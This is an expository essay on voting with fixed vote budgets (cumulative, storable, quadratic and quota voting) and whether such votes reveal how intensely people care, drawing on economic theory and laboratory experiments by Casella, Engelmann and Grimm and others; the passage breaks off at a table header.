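# Strategic Voting with a Fixed Budget of Votes: Do the Votes Show How Much People Care?

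## How a budget of votes works and what each voter has to guess

Some voting rules give each person a fixed number of votes, points or credits, called a vote budget, and let that person decide how to spread them over several decisions. A town could put four proposals on one ballot and give every resident four votes, and a resident who cares only about the school proposal could put all four on it. Economists and electoral reformers have proposed such rules mainly to address a weakness of majority rule that the political scientist Robert Dahl described in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Under majority rule, a voter who barely prefers yes adds as much to the result as a voter whose livelihood depends on no. Dahl thought that even people who find majority rule reasonable elsewhere might find it intolerable when just over half of voters slightly prefer one option and just under half very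 strongly prefer the other. "Probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation," he wrote, in a passage that Kendall and Carey (1968) quote in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*.

In *Voting Squared* (2015), the lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl imagine a town voting on a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, while 11,000 others would each rather save $2. The 11,000 win, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. A voter's intensity on a decision is how much that voter gains if it goes their way rather than the other way, so the intensities here are $100 and $2.

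Not everyone accepts that intensity should count. Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl gives no ethical reason for his view and falls back on the value of stability. They are no happier with Henry Mayo, who granted that, put in such artificial terms, it would offend common sense for a lukewarm bare majority to overrule a passionate minority of almost the same size. Mayo's only defence, they write, is that the case would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities. Their own example is a dinner party deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four people hardly mind, and the tired Mr. Smith cares enormously, so some theorists would say at once that he ought to have his way. Kendall and Carey distance themselves from the idea that intense preferences "should get the green light just because they are intense." The people who design budget rules have mostly taken the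 other side, with a condition attached. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, want a rule that treats everyone equally and lets an intense minority win if, but only if, the majority's preferences are weak. (Ordinary elections may do a little of this already. Seth Hill, in *Frustrated Majorities*, argues that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority because they can be surer of its votes.)

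If a vote should reflect how much people care, somebody has to find out how much they care. Asking them does not work well, because they can exaggerate without giving anything up. As Posner and Weyl point out, a person who would pay $10 for a project might as well claim $100. The assembly of ancient Sparta had the same problem. Citizens shouted for the option they liked, and judges shut in a nearby house decided which shout was louder. With a budget of votes, a person who gives more votes to the park has fewer left for the school. The hope is that people will give the most votes to what they care about most, so that the totals carry information that a head count leaves out.

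### The ballots

Cumulative voting, the oldest of the relevant rules, lets voters in an election for several seats give more than one vote to the same candidate. Suppose a town has three seats to fill, five candidates and 1,000 voters with three votes each. A voter can give one vote to each of three candidates, two votes to one and one to another, or all three to a single candidate, which is known as plumping. If 260 voters plump for the same person, that person gets 780 votes. The other 740 voters have 2,220 votes between them. To keep that person out, they would have to give three other candidates more than 780 votes each, which would take more than 2,340 votes. With three seats, just over a quarter of the voters can therefore be sure of winning one, provided they agree on whom to plump for.

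Under storable votes, each voter has a budget of votes to use across several separate yes-or-no decisions, and each vote counts as one. Alessandra Casella (2005) introduced the idea in *Storable votes*, with the European Central Bank as her running example. Each member of its Governing Council would get one vote at every monthly meeting on interest rates and could save it, so a member who abstained once could cast two votes the next time. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) ran laboratory tests of a version in which members receive the whole budget at the start. Suppose nine members have four votes each to use on four proposals. Five members mildly oppose the first proposal and cast one vote each against it. The other four strongly favor it and cast two votes each, so it passes by eight to five. Those four then have two votes each for the remaining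 three proposals, while the other five have three each.

The two rules are similar, but Casella stresses that voters in a cumulative election spend all their votes at once, in a single contest with many options. Voters who can save votes for later meetings learn as they go about their own future preferences and about how many votes their opponents still hold.

In quadratic voting, casting x votes on a decision costs x squared, so one vote costs 1, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. In the form that Posner and Weyl proposed, people pay in dollars and the organisers then return the money to all voters in equal shares. A budget version replaces the dollars with credits, artificial money that every voter gets in the same amount and can use only in the vote. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) formally defines this version, in which each voter has a whole number B of credits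 and can spend no more than B in total across a list of issues. With 100 credits and ten proposals, a voter could cast ten votes on one proposal, five on each of four (twenty in total), or three on each of the ten (thirty in total, with ten credits left over). Concentrating votes on fewer proposals quickly reduces the total number a voter can cast. This is the main practical difference from storable votes, where a voter with 100 votes can cast all 100 however they are divided.

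### The best way to spend a budget

A vote benefits the voter only if it changes the outcome, so a self-interested voter should consider both how much they care about each decision and how likely one more vote is to change the result. That likelihood, called the pivotal probability, is tiny in a large electorate. In an example from Kaplow and Kominers (2016), a person who would gain $10,000 from a different result has a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal, so casting the vote is worth one cent to them.

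Write v for the voter's intensity on an issue, p for the pivotal probability there and x for the number of votes the voter casts on it. Assume an electorate so large that the voter's own votes do not change p, so that the hundredth vote has the same chance of tipping the result as the first. Each vote on an issue then adds p times v to what the voter can expect to gain, and the whole ballot is worth

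p₁v₁x₁ + p₂v₂x₂ + p₃v₃x₃ + …

The voter wants to make this sum as large as the budget allows.

If every vote uses one unit of the budget, a voter should put the next vote on the issue where p times v is highest, where p is the chance that one more vote changes the outcome and v is how much the voter cares about it. Casting that vote doesn't change p or v, so every later vote should go to the same issue. The best ballot therefore puts the entire budget on one issue, even if its p times v is only slightly higher than the runner-up's.

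With the squared price there is a reason to stop. Going from one vote to two costs 3 credits, from two to three costs 5, from three to four costs 7, and in general an additional vote on an issue that already has x votes costs about 2x credits. A credit spent there brings in roughly pv/2x. If that figure is higher on one issue than on another, the voter gains by moving a credit across, and the moving stops only when the figure is the same everywhere. That happens when x is proportional to p times v. The size of the budget, B, fixes the constant:

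x₁ = √B × p₁v₁ / √((p₁v₁)² + (p₂v₂)² + (p₃v₃)² + …)

Suppose a voter has 100 credits and three issues, a park, a library and a bus line, with intensities of 50, 30 and 20. If the three votes are equally likely to be close, p is the same for all of them and drops out of the formula. The squares of the intensities add up to 3,800, whose square root is about 61.6, so the quadratic ballot comes to 8.1 votes on the park, 4.9 on the library and 3.2 on the bus line, in proportion to the intensities. (If only whole votes are allowed, the best choice is 8, 5 and 3, which uses 98 credits.) If each vote instead takes one credit, the voter puts all 100 on the park.

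Now suppose the voter comes to believe that the library vote is three times as likely to be close as either of the others. The voter's preferences are the same, but p times v is now 50, 90 and 20, so both ballots change.

| Issue | Intensity | Quadratic votes, equal odds | Quadratic votes, library three times as likely to be close | One-for-one votes, equal odds | One-for-one votes, library three times as likely to be close |
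|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 50 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Library | 30 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Bus line | 20 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

On the one-for-one ballot, the voter puts every vote on the park until they think the library is more than five-thirds as likely as the park to be close, and then moves every vote to the library. On the quadratic ballot, the split shifts a little with each small change in the voter's beliefs, which also reduces the loss from a wrong guess. If the park and the library are actually equally likely to be close and the voter has wrongly cast the library-heavy ballot, the quadratic voter still gets about 87 percent of the best attainable expected gain, while the one-for-one voter gets 60 percent.

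Why the square, and not some other rising price? Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, work through prices of the form x to the power a, and find that a voter's best number of votes on a decision grows with intensity to the power 1/(a − 1). The same exponent turns up when the voter spreads a fixed budget. At a = 2 it equals one, and votes are proportional to intensity as long as p is constant. At a = 1.5 it equals two, so that the ballot above would show the park, library and bus line in the ratio 25 to 9 to 4, which overstates the gap between them. At a = 3 votes follow the square root of intensity and the gap looks too small. As a falls towards one the whole budget drifts to the favourite issue, and as it grows very large everybody ends up casting about one vote on everything, as in an ordinary referendum. (Lalley and Weyl build an efficiency theorem for whole electorates on this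 property of the square.)

### Reading a ballot backwards

Suppose a council clerk has only the finished ballot, with votes of 4.8, 8.6 and 1.9, and wants to know what the voter cares about. The voter might have intensities of 50, 30 and 20 and expect a close vote on the library. Or the voter might want the library most, with intensities of 50, 90 and 20, and think the three votes equally likely to be close. Both voters would cast the same ballot, because the votes on each issue reflect intensity multiplied by a guess about other people. The ballot therefore shows relative intensity only when the guesses are the same across issues. A one-for-one ballot is harder still to read, because even with equal guesses it shows which issue the voter cares about most but not by how much. Intensities of 50, 30 and 20 produce the same 100 votes for the park as intensities of 50, 49 and 1. To separate intensity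 from guess, a researcher needs information from outside the ballot, such as a laboratory experiment in which the experimenter sets the intensities, or a survey that asks separately how much each issue matters.

Pivotal probabilities can differ greatly between issues that look similar. Suppose 10,000 other people each cast one vote on an issue, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 0.8 percent. If each person instead votes yes with a probability of 50.75 percent, the chance falls to about 0.26 percent. At 52 percent it is about one in 376,000. So a lean of less than one percentage point, far too small for most polls to detect, can produce the threefold difference that reversed the ballot in the example. These figures overstate the problem because they assume that the voter knows the lean exactly. A real voter would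 have to average over a range of possible leans, which gives smaller ratios. But the chances will still differ greatly between an issue on which everyone expects a landslide and one on which everyone expects a very close result, and voters often know which is which.

The voter also has to guess how other people will spend their budgets. If the others cast an average of three votes each on the library, in varying amounts, where they would otherwise have cast one, the gap between the two sides varies over a range about three times as wide. One extra vote is then only about a third as likely to close the gap. A contest that everyone expects to be close can therefore attract so many votes that each one is less likely to change the result than people thought. Because what each voter should expect depends on what the others expect, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in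 which nobody gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. Whether actual voters come close to an equilibrium is an empirical question.

There is reason to doubt that many voters try to guess p, the chance that their votes decide an issue. With credits, the overall level of p does not matter to the best ballot. If every pivotal probability halves, each issue keeps its share, because credits have no other use and the voter may as well spend them all. (With dollars it does matter, because a voter who thinks the odds are tiny keeps the money.) But Kaplow and Kominers's one cent applies here too. The formula holds best in a large electorate, where the reward for following it is close to nothing. A voter who loses 13 percent of a cent by guessing wrongly has little motive to study the polls, and may fill in the ballot to make a point, out of habit, or because a party sent instructions.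 A voter who never thinks about closeness in effect treats every p as equal, so their quadratic ballot is a cleaner record of relative intensity than a shrewd, well-informed voter's.

The literature on quadratic voting also assumes equal odds, but across voters rather than across decisions. Lalley and Weyl assume that all voters agree on the pivotal probability of a given decision, an idea they trace to Dennis Mueller in 1973 and Charles Laine in 1977. Under that assumption, each person's votes on the decision are the same multiple of that person's intensity, which Lalley and Weyl need in order to add up different people's votes (whether such sums mean anything is a separate dispute among welfare economists). Comparing one person's votes across several decisions requires instead that the person put the same odds on all of them. Either assumption can hold without the other. If a whole town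 agreed that the library vote would be close and the park vote would not, votes on the library would be comparable between residents, but every ballot would misstate how much its author cares about the library compared with the park. Voters also do not agree exactly on the odds. Lalley and Weyl's earlier paper, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), acknowledges that voters in equilibrium do not buy votes strictly in proportion to their values. Posner and Weyl explain why the gap is wider in small groups: a person with extreme views knows that the group contains at least one extremist, and so judges the chance of a tie differently from moderate neighbours who assume that everyone is like them.

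The advice to put every vote on one issue also depends on a large electorate. It follows from the assumption that a voter's last vote is as likely to matter as the first. That assumption is false in a small committee, where a member's own votes change the odds. If the other eight members of a nine-person board have each cast one vote on an issue and split four to four, the ninth member's first vote decides it and any further votes on it do nothing.

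## Storable votes in a small committee: theory and laboratory test

Casella models storable votes in a small committee, where a member's own votes change the odds. The committee decides one proposal at each of a fixed number of meetings. Members get a vote each time and can save it for later, as in her central bank example. They can see how many votes the others have left, but they do not know how much the others care, or how much they themselves will care about later proposals. Casella assumes that each member's intensity is drawn at random at every meeting, independently of other members' intensities and the member's own past ones, with yes and no equally likely. She concedes in a footnote that this assumption is not ideal for a central bank. It also leaves out any group that keeps losing to the same majority.

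Casella wanted a voting rule that the European Union might use. It would let a government win more often when a fundamental interest was at stake, but the government would give up some of its influence over later decisions.

### Two members and two proposals

Suppose the committee has two members, Anna and Ben, and two meetings. Their intensities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. A member gains points equal to their intensity if a decision goes their way and nothing otherwise. Both cast all their remaining votes at the second meeting because there is no reason to save them. Their only choice is whether to cast the first vote at the first meeting or save it.

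Half the time Anna and Ben agree, and the votes make no difference. When they disagree, whoever casts more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Anna therefore gets her way with probability 1 if she casts more votes than Ben, 3/4 if they cast the same number and 1/2 if she casts fewer. Casting her vote raises this probability from 3/4 to 1 if Ben saves his and from 1/2 to 3/4 if he casts his, a gain of 1/4 either way. A saved vote gives her the same gain at the second meeting, where it moves her from behind to level or from level to ahead. So the vote is worth a quarter of today's intensity if she casts it and a quarter of 50 if she saves it. She should cast it when her intensity is above 50, whatever she thinks Ben will do.

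Both members do better this way. Without saving, each expects 37.5 points per proposal, or 75 in all. With saving, Anna gets her way on the first proposal seven times in eight when it is worth more than 50 points to her and five times in eight when it is worth less, so she expects 40.6 points from it. She still expects 37.5 from the second, for a total of 78.1.

The best strategy is much harder to find for larger committees and longer series of meetings, but it keeps the same form. Casting another vote today reduces Anna's future influence by the same amount whether her intensity today is 40 or 60, while the benefit is larger at 60. If the extra vote is worth casting at 40, it is worth casting at 60 too. A member's best number of votes therefore never falls as intensity rises, a property that Casella calls monotonicity. Since a member has only a few votes, the strategy is a set of intensity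 thresholds, or cutpoints. With three votes available, a member might cast one vote below an intensity of 35, two between 35 and 67, and three above 67.

The thresholds usually depend on what the other members will do. Anna and Ben's two-member committee is a special case, and adding a third member, Carla, shows why. In the version that Casella and colleagues later tested in the laboratory, each member has one ordinary vote for each of the two proposals, plus two extra votes to use as they like. Suppose Anna thinks that Ben and Carla will each put both extra votes on the first proposal with probability q and otherwise keep both for the second.

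If neither of them spends now, Anna's three votes beat them even when both oppose her. If exactly one spends, her three votes can beat that person when the other takes her side. If both spend, her extra votes are useless. Either Ben and Carla cancel out, in which case a single vote from Anna decides, or they join forces with six votes. So her extra votes have no effect on the first proposal with probability q², and by the same reasoning no effect on the second with probability (1 − q)². Her threshold for spending them on the first proposal is

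50 × (1 − (1 − q)²) / (1 − q²)

At q = 0.5 this is 50. It rises to about 66 if Anna thinks the others are a little more eager, at q = 0.6, and falls to 38 at q = 0.4. At q = 0.75 it is above 100, so she should hold back her extra votes however much she cares about the first proposal. This is a case of a general formula that Casella and colleagues derive in an appendix to their working paper. With two proposals, each threshold equals average intensity multiplied by the chance that the vote is pivotal later, divided by the chance that it is pivotal now.

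Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If Ben and Carla always cast two votes on each proposal, they either cancel each other out or outvote Anna by at least four to three, so it makes no difference how she splits her votes. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to cast two votes on every proposal, which gives the same outcomes as ordinary majority rule. In another equilibrium, everyone switches from one vote to three at an intensity of 50. In a third, everyone switches from one vote to two at 35 and from two to three at 67.

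When two members have the same number of votes left and use the same thresholds, the one who casts more votes on a proposal cares about it at least as much as the other. When they have different numbers left, the one who casts more may care less. At the last meeting, an observer can't tell from the votes how much members care about the proposal, because everyone casts all their remaining votes. If Anna casts three votes on the final proposal, the observer can infer only that she did not care much about the first.

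### When saving votes raises welfare

Casella proves that with two members, storable votes raise expected welfare however intensities are distributed, and that the relative gain never shrinks as the number of meetings grows. With two meetings, any threshold strictly between the lowest and highest intensity does better than not saving votes, even if it isn't the right one, as long as both members use it.

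With three members the gain can disappear. Suppose Ben and Carla cast their votes at the first meeting and Anna saves hers. At the second meeting Anna has two votes and the others have one each. If both oppose her, the vote is tied and she wins half the time on a coin toss, although nothing suggests that she cares more than they do. The members' average chance of getting their way at that meeting falls from 75 percent to about 71 percent. If all intensities are equally likely, the gain at the first meeting does not make up for this loss.

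Majority rule also works much better in committees with an odd number of members, because there are no ties. The table below gives predictions by Casella and colleagues for the laboratory version, with as many extra votes as proposals. It shows the predicted share of surplus. A score of 0 means that chance settles every proposal on which the members disagree, and 100 means that the side with the larger total intensity always wins. (Adding up intensities across people is unproblematic here because they are amounts of money set by the experimenters.)

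| Members | Majority rule | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals | Best joint thresholds, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 53 | 58 |
| 3 | 86 | 80 to 86, depending on the equilibrium | 81 | 89 |
| 4 | 73 | 83 | 85 | 88 |
| 5 | 88 | 86 or 88 | 86 | 92 |
| 6 | 81 | 87 | 86 | 91 |

The last column assumes that members could agree on thresholds and stick to them. Storable votes then beat majority rule in every row, so the problem with three or five members is that each spends votes too aggressively for the good of the group.

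Casella concludes that storable votes should raise expected welfare if any one of three conditions holds: there are enough voters, preferences are not too polarised, or the series of meetings is long enough that the distorted last one matters little. In her two-meeting example with equally likely intensities, only committees of three and five do worse than under majority rule. Polarisation matters because members who feel strongly about nearly every proposal have no unimportant decisions from which to take votes. She bases these conditions on worked cases and simulations, and the third takes effect slowly. With three members and equally likely intensities, storable votes did worst relative to majority rule when there were three meetings and improved after that, but they had still not caught up at the longest horizon she simulated.

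Members could also shift influence between decisions by trading votes. Casella finds that with two members and two meetings this gives the same result as storing them. With three members, the one who buys a vote controls the first decision, the one who sells it controls the second, and the third has no say in either. Storable votes do better in every such example she tried. In her scheme, a member who casts several votes and loses still uses them up. Macías (2024) has since proposed a variant in which the votes that members use up depend only on the number cast for the winning side.

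### The laboratory test

Working out equilibrium thresholds for three or six people is difficult, and real committee members are unlikely to do it. Casella and colleagues wanted to know whether the benefits would remain if people didn't. They recruited 182 students at Caltech and UCLA for thirteen sessions. The computer sorted the students into groups of two, three or six, and each group voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one ordinary vote per proposal and as many extra votes as there were proposals.

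For each proposal, the computer gave every student a nonzero whole number between −100 and 100, with all values equally likely. A student with −55 earned 55 points if the proposal failed and nothing if it passed. Students saw their own number for the current proposal, but not other students' numbers or their own later ones. They chose only how many votes to cast, and the computer cast them for the outcome that would earn the student points. After each vote, they saw the result and how many votes each group member had used. After each game, the computer formed new groups and the game started again, 30 times in all but one session. The students earned about $25 an hour.

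The first test was whether people cast more votes when their number was higher. For each student, the researchers counted the fewest choices they would have to change to make the whole record monotonic, and took this as a share of all the student's choices to get an error rate. In every two-proposal session, more than half of the students had an error rate below 10 percent, meaning at most two errors in 30 choices. Across these sessions, 95 of the 99 students were below 40 percent, compared with only two of 21 simulated people voting at random, and those two only just. In the three-proposal sessions, more than half of the students were again below 10 percent, while the lowest rate among simulated random voters was 45 percent. Practice helped a little, with the share of students below 5 percent rising from 45 percent in the first ten rounds to over 60 percent afterwards.

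The thresholds themselves were mostly wrong. The next table gives the median thresholds for the two-proposal sessions. A pair such as 36, 68 means casting one vote up to an intensity of 36, two votes up to 68 and three above that.

| Members | Equilibrium thresholds | Median thresholds, Caltech | Median thresholds, UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50, 50 | 36, 68 and 38, 58 (two sessions) | 37, 62 |
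| 3 | 35, 67 (the nearest of several) | 36, 70 | 38, 73 |
| 6 | 45, 55 | 32, 66 | 30, 65 |

In a group of two, a member should never cast two votes on the first proposal, whatever the other person does, for the reason that applied to Anna and Ben. The students often did. They used roughly the same thresholds whether they had one opponent or five, although the pivotal probabilities differ. The three-person groups appear to have found an equilibrium only because one of the equilibria happens to lie near these thresholds. The students seem to have followed a rule of thumb, dividing the range of intensities into rough thirds and casting one, two or three votes accordingly. Their behavior hardly changed with experience. In the groups of two, the median thresholds moved from 33 and 61 in the early rounds to 36 and 63 in the later ones.

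Students did pay some attention to how many votes others still held. Casella and colleagues looked at the second of three proposals in groups of two, when a student had three extra votes left. Against an opponent with one extra vote, the student should cast two or three votes, and students in this position never cast four and very rarely cast one. Against an opponent with three extra votes, the student should cast either one or four, but students cast two or three about as often.

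Even so, the groups earned almost exactly what they would have earned in equilibrium. For each session, Casella and colleagues compared the realised share of surplus with the share that equilibrium play would have produced with the same numbers dealt by the computer. A straight line through the thirteen points explains 97.5 percent of the variation, and the researchers could not distinguish it statistically from perfect agreement. Compared with one vote per proposal, the realised share was on average 38 points higher in groups of two and 4 points higher in groups of six. In groups of three it was 3 points lower, so the experiment also reproduced the case in which storable votes do harm.

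### Why the wrong thresholds cost so little

In the game with two members and two proposals, if Ben plays the equilibrium strategy, Anna expects 78.1 points from playing it too and 77.8 from using the rule of thirds. The instructions for one of these sessions set the exchange rate at 70 cents per 100 points, so the mistake costs her about a quarter of a cent per round. The loss is small because the two strategies differ only for intensities between 33 and 67, where she casts two votes under the rule of thirds instead of one or three. In those cases she cares about as much today as she expects to care tomorrow, so it makes little difference how she divides her votes between the two proposals.

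If both members use the rule of thirds, each expects 78.7 points, more than in equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy is to switch straight from one vote to three, so two members who follow it cast equal numbers half the time, and a coin toss settles any disagreement. With thirds they tie only one time in three, so the person who cares more wins more often. Thirds is not an equilibrium, because Anna could do better by switching to the equilibrium strategy while Ben kept to thirds. Among the 36 students in groups of two, Casella and colleagues found 25 whose thresholds would earn more than the equilibrium payoff against an average opponent, so some of the students' errors unintentionally helped both members.

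Earnings did fall in every version of the game when the researchers simulated students who chose their number of votes at random. Earnings depend mainly on casting more votes when one cares more, and nearly everyone did that. The remaining errors also tended to reduce earnings only slightly. A logit equilibrium fitted the students' choices best overall. In this model, people make mistakes, but they make those with larger losses less often and expect others to do the same. It fitted better in every session than a model in which people play the equilibrium strategy but sometimes err at random.

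So the students did not have to guess well, but the experiment also made guessing easy. All proposals came from the same random process, so nobody could know in advance that one vote would be closer than another. The students had to guess only how many votes the others would use. In the earlier example of a park and a library, the one-for-one voter lost 40 percent of the attainable gain by misjudging which vote would be close, an error the students could not make. They also read their intensity off a screen, which a committee member cannot do. The experiment is good evidence that people use more votes on what they care about when the decisions differ in no other way.

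### A chair who sets the order

The decisions on a real agenda differ from one another, and somebody draws up the agenda. When she first proposed storable votes, Casella worried that whoever controlled the agenda could exhaust the other members' votes before bringing up the proposal they cared about most. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studies this problem under a simpler rule, which also suits large electorates. Each member has one ordinary vote per proposal and a single bonus vote, and knows from the start how much they care about every proposal. If the order is fixed in advance, there is an equilibrium in which every member uses the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most.

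The simpler rule also allows her to put a figure on how varied a member's intensities must be. With an odd number of members n and T proposals, a bonus vote of suitably small weight is sure to raise expected welfare if

(expected highest intensity) / (average intensity) > T(n + 1) / (T(n − 1) + 2)

With three members and three proposals, the right-hand side is 1.5. If intensities from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the highest of a member's three intensities averages 75, which is 1.5 times the mean of 50, so the bonus vote neither helps nor hurts. With five members the requirement drops to about 1.29, which the same intensities satisfy. If everyone always cared equally about everything, the ratio of highest to mean intensity would be 1 and the condition would fail for any committee.

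Suppose one member, the chair, announces the order of the proposals after seeing their own intensities. The chair can choose any order without penalty, and the order does not bind the chair's later votes, so it can work as cheap talk, a message that matters only if others believe it. Suppose also that there are two proposals and two other members, Ben and Carla, and that everyone understands that the chair puts their own favourite first and will spend the bonus vote on it. On the second proposal, Ben's bonus vote has the same chance of being useful whatever Carla does. On the first, it is useless if Carla also uses hers there, because she and the chair then have two votes each and either cancel out or beat him by four to two. If Carla does so with probability r, Ben's bonus vote is worth 1 − r times as much on the first proposal as on the second.

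In equilibrium r is one third, and Ben puts his bonus vote on the first proposal only if he cares at least one and a half times as much about it as about the second. If his intensities are 60 and 50, he puts it on the second. His vote then misidentifies the proposal he cares about more, because he has correctly worked out what someone else will do. The chair benefits because the others avoid competing for the same proposal.

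There are other equilibria. In one, which always exists, the chair picks the order at random, the others ignore it, and everyone backs their own favourite. With three proposals, there is also one in which the chair never puts the favourite first but is equally likely to put it second or third, so the order only partly reveals the favourite. For the committees in the experiment, Casella calculates that the signal leaves the chair at most about 2 percent better off than the other members and barely changes total welfare.

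Casella tested this with 112 students at New York University, who voted on three proposals in groups of three or four, with one bonus vote each. In some rounds the computer chose the order of the proposals, and in others the members took turns choosing it as chair. When the computer set the order, students failed to put the bonus vote where the equilibrium strategy would put it 8 percent of the time. When a chair set it, the error rate was 10 percent if Casella assumed that the order conveyed nothing, 13 percent if it conveyed part of the chair's priorities, and 15 percent if it revealed the chair's favourite.

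The students therefore mostly ignored the signal, and the chairs hardly sent a clear one. Chairs put their favourite first 39 percent of the time, second 19 percent and third 42 percent. About four in ten always put it in the same place, but none of the 19 groups had a chair whose consistent habit led all the later chairs to do the same. Casella looked at the rounds in which a chair had been consistent and the others had had time to notice. These included 27 decisions in which backing one's own favourite and responding to the signal required different votes, and the students backed their favourite in 22 of them. She cautiously leans towards the view that they did not realise an agenda could carry a message.

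For that reason, the votes were a better guide to intensity. Almost 70 percent of the students put the bonus vote on their top proposal more than nine times out of ten, even with a chair in control. As in the earlier experiment, earnings were very close to the predictions. In groups of three they were about the same as under majority rule, and in groups of four they were clearly higher. If the students had put their bonus votes on the proposals they cared about least, the share of surplus would have been 12 percent lower in groups of three and 20 percent lower in groups of four. The chair's advantage over the other members was always below 1 percent.

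Casella points out that the chair in her study had very little power. The list of proposals was fixed and public, and the chair announced the whole order before anyone voted. A chair would have more power if they could choose the next proposal after seeing who had already used their bonus vote, or keep a proposal off the list. She suspects that the results would carry over to such a chair, but she did not test this.

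## Limiting how often a voter may claim to care strongly

The students in the storable-votes experiment gave something up each time they cast an extra vote. When people can claim to care strongly without giving anything up, they exaggerate. In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2008) paired participants at Royal Holloway and had each pair choose between two versions of a joint project, about which they always disagreed. Getting the preferred version was worth 60 pence to someone who cared strongly and 30 pence to someone who cared weakly. Both intensities were equally likely, and participants knew only their own. Each said "strong" or "weak", the stronger claim won, and a coin toss settled ties. Over 40 rounds with changing partners, people who cared weakly admitted it 7 percent of the time. Half of the 24 participants said "strong"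 in every round.

Each person earns more by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate, both earn less than if they had been honest. Two honest people earn an average of 26.25 pence each per round. Someone who always says "strong" to an honest partner earns 33.75 pence and leaves the partner with 15. If both always say "strong", a coin toss decides every round and each earns 22.5 pence.

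In a single yes-or-no vote, no rule can both use voters' reports of how strongly they feel and keep those reports honest. If saying "strong" raised the chance of a yes, everyone who weakly preferred yes would say it too. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that having three or more options does not help, even though voters could then also report how far their second choice falls below their first. He considered rules under which voters report cardinal utilities, numbers that measure how much better one option is than another, and the outcome may be a lottery. He required a rule to be strategy-proof, meaning that each voter has a report that is best whatever the others do, and to choose any option that everybody ranks first. With three or more options, only random dictatorships meet both requirements. In a random dictatorship, the organisers draw one voter, with chances fixed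 in advance, and that voter's favorite wins regardless of how strongly anyone feels.

*Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows that if a voting rule makes honesty each voter's best strategy, and small changes in the reported numbers never make the outcome jump, the rule can use only people's rankings. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) reports a 2010 proof by the economist Rafael Hortala-Vallve that, for a finite set of yes-or-no decisions without payments, no nontrivial rule makes honesty best whatever the other voters' preferences are.

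Hylland's theorem applies only to voting rules under which a voter's best report is best whatever the others do. Storable votes don't meet this condition, since Anna's best threshold in a committee of three depends on what she expects from Ben and Carla. A designer can avoid the theorem by requiring only that honesty be a voter's best choice on average, given reasonable expectations about the others.

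### Ten decisions and five strong claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, propose limiting how often voters may claim to care strongly. Over many linked decisions, each voter must report each strength of preference as often as one would expect that voter to hold it.

Suppose Anna and Ben have ten yes-or-no decisions to make. On each one, each of them is equally likely to favor yes or no, and equally likely to care strongly (60 points) or weakly (30 points). These preferences are drawn independently for each person and each decision. On average a person cares strongly about five of the ten, so each must mark exactly five decisions "strong" and five "weak". If they agree on a decision, they get the outcome they both favor. If they disagree, "strong" beats "weak", and a coin toss breaks ties.

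Suppose Anna cares strongly about exactly five decisions. She would like to mark a sixth as strong, but then she has to mark one of her five as weak. Ben has marked half of his decisions "strong", and she does not know which, so when they disagree she wins three times in four with a strong mark and one time in four with a weak one. Since they disagree half the time, a strong mark instead of a weak one gains her a quarter of her intensity on that decision. She gains 15 points on a decision she cares strongly about and 7.5 on one she doesn't, so moving the mark loses her 7.5 points. As Jackson and Sonnenschein put it, linking lets the organisers ask "Which decision do you care more about?", and a voter has no reason to answer falsely.

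Ben's quota also protects Anna, because he can claim to care strongly about only five decisions, whatever his strategy. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that when there are many decisions, a voter who is as honest as the quota allows can secure close to the intended payoff, however the others behave. Every equilibrium must therefore give payoffs close to the intended ones.

The quota forces some false marks. Anna has exactly five strong cases only about a quarter of the time. If she has seven, she must mark two of them "weak", and if she has three, she must mark two weak cases "strong". On average 1.23 of her ten marks, or 12 percent, are false. When Anna and Ben disagree and one of them cares more, the chance that the one who cares less wins is also 12 percent. If they voted on each decision and tossed a coin when they disagreed, that chance would be 50 percent.

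| Linked decisions | Strong claims required | Average number of false marks | Chance that the person who cares less wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 100 | 50 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 12.6 | 1.3% |

The number of false marks grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so quadrupling the decisions halves the share of marks that are false. The general theorem covers any finite list of intensities and any number of voters. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to loosen one bound in the original paper, but the share of false reports still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

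With three or more voters, Jackson and Sonnenschein need an extra safeguard because a group could coordinate its marks. Their rule compares each group's marks with those of independent voters and replaces suspicious ones with random marks. This seems hard to defend in a real town, because neighbors who all care about the same road would look just like conspirators.

### Twenty strong claims in forty rounds

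Engelmann and Grimm tested the quota on another 24 participants, who played the same game for 40 rounds with changing partners but could each say "strong" at most 20 times. People who cared weakly now admitted it 86 percent of the time. But people who cared strongly said so 85 percent of the time, down from 97 percent without a quota, because some had used up their claims and others, as they wrote afterwards, were afraid of running out.

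The researchers also tried several arrangements without a quota, to see whether people would hold back if they had to deal with each other again. Two people who stay together can enforce their own quota, for example by each claiming "strong" once in every two rounds and retaliating if the other claims it twice. The next table uses the same scale as the storable-votes figures, from 0 for chance to 100 for the best possible result.

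| Arrangement | Weak preferences reported honestly | Strong preferences reported honestly | Realised share of surplus |
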